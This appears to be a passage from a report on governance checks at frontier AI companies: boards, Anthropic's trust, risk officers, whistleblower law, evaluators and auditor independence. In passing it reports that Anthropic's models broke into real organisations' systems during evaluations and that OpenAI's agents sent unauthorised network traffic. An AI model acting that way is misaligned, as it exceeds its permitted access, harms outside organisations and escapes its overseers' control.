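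Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, gave the best public description of OpenAI's governance when she listed the conditions of its restructuring in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

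The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings. The chair receives everything the directors receive, plus further safety information. This is better access than an ordinary outside director has, but managers still produce most of the material. For example, the committee would not have known about the Medicare breach before OpenAI's staff found it.

When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Jennings's conditions required at least two of the foundation's directors to be off the company's board within a year. Even then, most of the foundation's directors could also be directors of the company they supervised.

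A legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be hard to use. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft and other investors joined the company's staff in pressing for his return, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. The power to halt one release may be more useful because using it does not put the whole company at risk.

### Anthropic's trust

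Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and public shareholders cannot outvote either the trust or the founders, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' majority decides the other three seats.

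Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. In October 2026 they added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The AI commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who are not AI specialists may depend more on what the company's staff tell them.

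Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. A company spokesperson said so in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the company's 2026 prospectus. But the trust can replace the four directors it elects, and those four could outvote the other three.

That majority is a single vote. Suppose Amodei should be dismissed, the other three directors support him, and each of the trust's four directors has an 80 per cent chance of voting to dismiss him. If the four decide independently, the chance that they all vote to dismiss him is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Directors who talk to each other will not decide independently, and one of the other three might join them, but one doubtful director could still be enough to keep him in his job.

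*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October, before the company listed its shares. That left three directors on each side, and Anthropic's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trust could have filled the seat, but until it did, its directors could not outvote Amodei without support from another director.

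It is harder to establish who can remove or weaken the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who designed the trust, says that a supermajority of shareholders could override the trustees and that the required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned how independent the trustees were, because the 2023 design also let the company and some long-standing shareholders enforce the trust agreement. loops found no override in the pre-listing charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

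thezvi reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees vote on a few special matters through Class E shares, which the company gives out almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Employees could therefore protect the trust by refusing to join the founders. But they work for the founders, and may find it hard to oppose them in a dispute about who should run the company.

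Until the Class F and Class E shares disappear, the trust depends partly on the goodwill of the people it is supposed to check. The shares disappear after a 450-day transition, which begins when fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days in a row (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*).

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust elected both. However, the company is using an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

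The table applies the three questions to the main check at each company.

| Company | Does it have information the chief executive does not filter? | Can it stop a decision? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly: the safety committee's chair attends board meetings, but managers write most of the papers | Yes: the committee can halt a release | The foundation's directors, most of whom also sat on the company's board in 2025 |
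| Anthropic | Partly: the trust receives safety briefings and can ask for outside reviews | Only indirectly: the trust can replace a majority of the directors | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on thezvi's reading |
| Google | Partly: auditors report directly to Alphabet's board | Yes: Alphabet's chief executive or board can overrule Hassabis | Page and Brin, through their votes |
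| Meta | Partly: auditors report directly to the board | In law, the board can | Zuckerberg, through his votes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Partly: auditors report directly to SpaceX's board | In law, the board can | Musk, through his votes |

The auditors in the last three rows mainly examine accounts. American law requires the audit committee of every listed company to hire and supervise the outside auditor, and to give employees a confidential way to report doubts about the accounting. An accountant at Meta who thinks the company has overstated its profits can therefore report this to the board without going through Zuckerberg, but that law doesn't require a similar channel for a safety researcher who wants to report a dangerous model.

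### Risk officers and internal auditors

Banks and hazardous industries have long tried to get bad news to the board by separating three jobs. The managers who run an operation are responsible for its risks. A risk officer with no sales or production targets questions the managers' assessments. Internal auditors check whether the safeguards work and report their findings to a board committee.

Reporting lines determine who can suppress a warning. American rules require the chief risk officer of a large bank to report both to the chief executive and directly to the board's risk committee. If the chief executive dismisses a warning, the committee should still hear it. The risk officer's pay must also be consistent with giving an objective assessment, which would be difficult if a bonus depended on how many loans the bank made.

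Before an AI company releases a model, a risk officer could take the model's safety test results to the board, along with any disagreement between the testers and the product team. Internal auditors could check whether the tests took place as described and whether staff had left failures out of the summary. Auditors can also find problems that nobody has reported. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found several cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

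These arrangements can fail when warnings do not reach the people making the decision. Before a rocket launch, controllers ask each station in turn whether it is ready, and one "no-go" holds the launch. But in January 1986, managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, overruled engineers who had advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster, found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice.

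Risk officers can also lose their jobs. In 2009, the year after the British bank HBOS nearly collapsed, its former head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, told a parliamentary committee that the bank had dismissed him after he warned it was growing too fast. Its former chief executive denied that the warning was the reason. Requiring the board to approve a risk officer's dismissal would make it harder to punish an officer for a warning, though a board that admires the chief executive might approve the dismissal anyway.

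### How published safety frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how far AI companies have committed to such practices. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. The paper includes the relevant quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores, so companies and critics can dispute individual judgements.

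The median company scored 18 per cent overall. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median score for governance, which covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency, was 20 per cent.

Most companies had not committed to having a risk officer, so the median score on that measure was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent because its framework described a similar role in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and that companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

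A company that combined the best governance practices of all 12 companies would score 75 per cent, 55 percentage points above the median. This gap was larger for governance than for any other area assessed. The novelty of AI can't fully explain the shortfall, because other AI companies had already adopted better practices and letting an auditor report to the board requires no scientific breakthrough.

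Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised, so a low score does not mean that it runs its safety work badly. They gave credit for having a commitment without judging how good it was, and another team might have chosen different weights. The scores are also a year old, and OpenAI has since been rewriting its rules. Low scores still matter because a chief executive can more easily drop a practice that the company has never written down.

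### Protection for staff who speak up

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to a superior, or bypass their managers and go to a colleague with authority to investigate the problem, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

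SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. If a safety researcher accused the chief executive of hiding test results, the other directors should hear about it even if the chief executive didn't want them to.

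This is the closest thing in American AI law to the confidential channel for accounting complaints, but it has several gaps:

- It does not cover contractors, or employees such as engineers and salespeople whose jobs do not include managing serious safety risks, although a more general California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities.
- A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Many warnings worth hearing concern smaller harms, or large ones that nobody can yet demonstrate.
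- It does not protect disclosures to journalists, the public or outside evaluators.

The last gap could matter in disputes like the one over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, though SB 53 might not have applied to them. An employee who wants to be sure of the law's protection should go to the attorney general or a superior before talking to an evaluator, even if the evaluator would understand the problem best.

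The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current employees, former employees and contractors who report concerns to Congress, federal agencies or their superiors. Workers could file retaliation complaints with the Department of Labor and later go to federal court, and companies could not use employment contracts to force the dispute into private arbitration. The bill would apply to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring 50 casualties. It would not give workers a general right to go to the press, and it would do little for those whose main fear is losing their colleagues' respect rather than their jobs.

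Legal protection also cannot make directors act on what they hear. Milliken and colleagues' interviews suggest that some employees stay silent because they think speaking up would be useless. Monthly updates might help if the company reports real changes, not just that it is still looking into the matter.

### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Hassabis said the direction was right but the details still needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. An embedded evaluator would see test results and internal discussions as they happened, rather than only what staff prepare for a visiting consultant.

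Embedded evaluators have good access to information but little power or independence. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that in most AI companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it unless a contract or law prevents this. The US nuclear regulator similarly stations inspectors at power plants, but they work for the government, and the regulator can order a plant to shut down.

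Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of frontier AI developers, and California's auditor registry is meant to identify who may conduct them. An audit required by law would be harder to avoid than a voluntary one, because a company could not cancel it after an unwelcome report. But an auditor normally examines whether a company followed its own rules, so a company could pass even if those rules let the chief executive release a dangerous model.

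The companies have also made promises to the federal government. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including all five in the table, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. The accord addresses many of the weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

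SB 53 is therefore a more dependable check than either the evaluators or the accord. It is already in force, and it requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, so a fine of that size would matter mainly for the publicity.

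Insurers could be another outside check, because they charge more for dangerous activities and can insist on safeguards. But Anthropic warned investors that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to the International Business Times. In that case, no insurer would be examining the company's precautions against the worst risks.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies begin by publishing a record of each important decision, which one company can do alone. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. Only an outside supervisor would see the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object safely. A contract could then give the supervisor the power to stop a model, and a law could make the arrangement permanent. Publication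 alone would make it harder to claim later that nobody had given a warning, but it would not stop a determined chief executive.

### Outsiders who know less, act slowly or lose their independence

Outside evaluators usually know less about a model than the people who built it, so they will sometimes block a safe one. Whether outside evaluation is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose a company proposes 100 releases, each worth 10, and two of them would each cause harm of 1,000. An evaluator who blocks one dangerous release and, by mistake, ten safe ones prevents harm of 1,000, while the company loses the 110 that the 11 blocked releases were worth. If each dangerous release would cause harm of only 50, the evaluator would do more harm than good.

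On these invented numbers, it would make sense to reserve an outsider's veto for the most dangerous models and leave ordinary product decisions to the company. Insiders can also misunderstand what they see. A United Nations panel found that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. An evaluator who had seen similar behaviour at another company might have recognised it sooner.

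Slow evaluation is a harder problem. If a company finishes an improved model every eight weeks and a thorough check takes twelve, either the evaluators fall further behind or the company releases models before the checks are finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish both durations so that outsiders can see when checking falls behind. Stock exchanges avoid some delay by deciding in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops automatically. An AI company could likewise decide in advance which test results would automatically hold back a model.

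Outsiders may also lose their independence. An auditor who wants the company's business next year has a reason to be lenient, and an embedded evaluator may come to like the people in the office or hope for a job there. There is good experimental evidence on auditors, though from a very different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a test of a reform of pollution audits at several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

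Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The researchers randomly assigned some factories to a new system that allocated auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

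A registry of approved AI auditors would do more good if it also assigned auditors to companies. If companies choose and pay their own auditors from the list, the auditors will still have a reason to please them. However, AI audits are harder to check than pollution readings because two competent evaluators can disagree about how dangerous a model is. Repeating some of the tests would catch an auditor who invented results, but not one who interpreted them generously.

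### When concentrated control protects caution

A founder with a majority of votes can also make a costly safety decision that shareholders would oppose. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic warned investors its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and deploy models and not to give in to business pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later, Anthropic announced it would delay training its next model.

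Shareholders could not have voted out the founders over the delay. At an ordinary company, an investor who disliked the delay could have campaigned for new directors, and the chief executive might have given way before a vote. Giving shareholders more power could therefore make a frontier AI company less safe, especially if most of the harm would fall on people who own none of its shares.

But the same votes protect careless decisions just as well. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times. Those shareholders could not force Zuckerberg to act because he held a majority of the votes. Concentrated control makes the company's safety depend on the founder's aims and beliefs about the risks, both of which may change.

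Control also doesn't free a founder from every commercial pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and nearly $70 billion of that falls due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. Although the founders can ignore a shareholder vote, the company still has to pay these bills, so it may be able to afford a short delay but not a long one.

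A company's founders could keep the power to delay a model on their own, so that shareholders could not overturn cautious decisions. To guard against reckless decisions by the founders, any release above an agreed level of risk would also need the consent of an independent committee. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee each have part of this design. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but it depends on a board that may share members with the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are financially independent, but they would have to work through the directors they elect.
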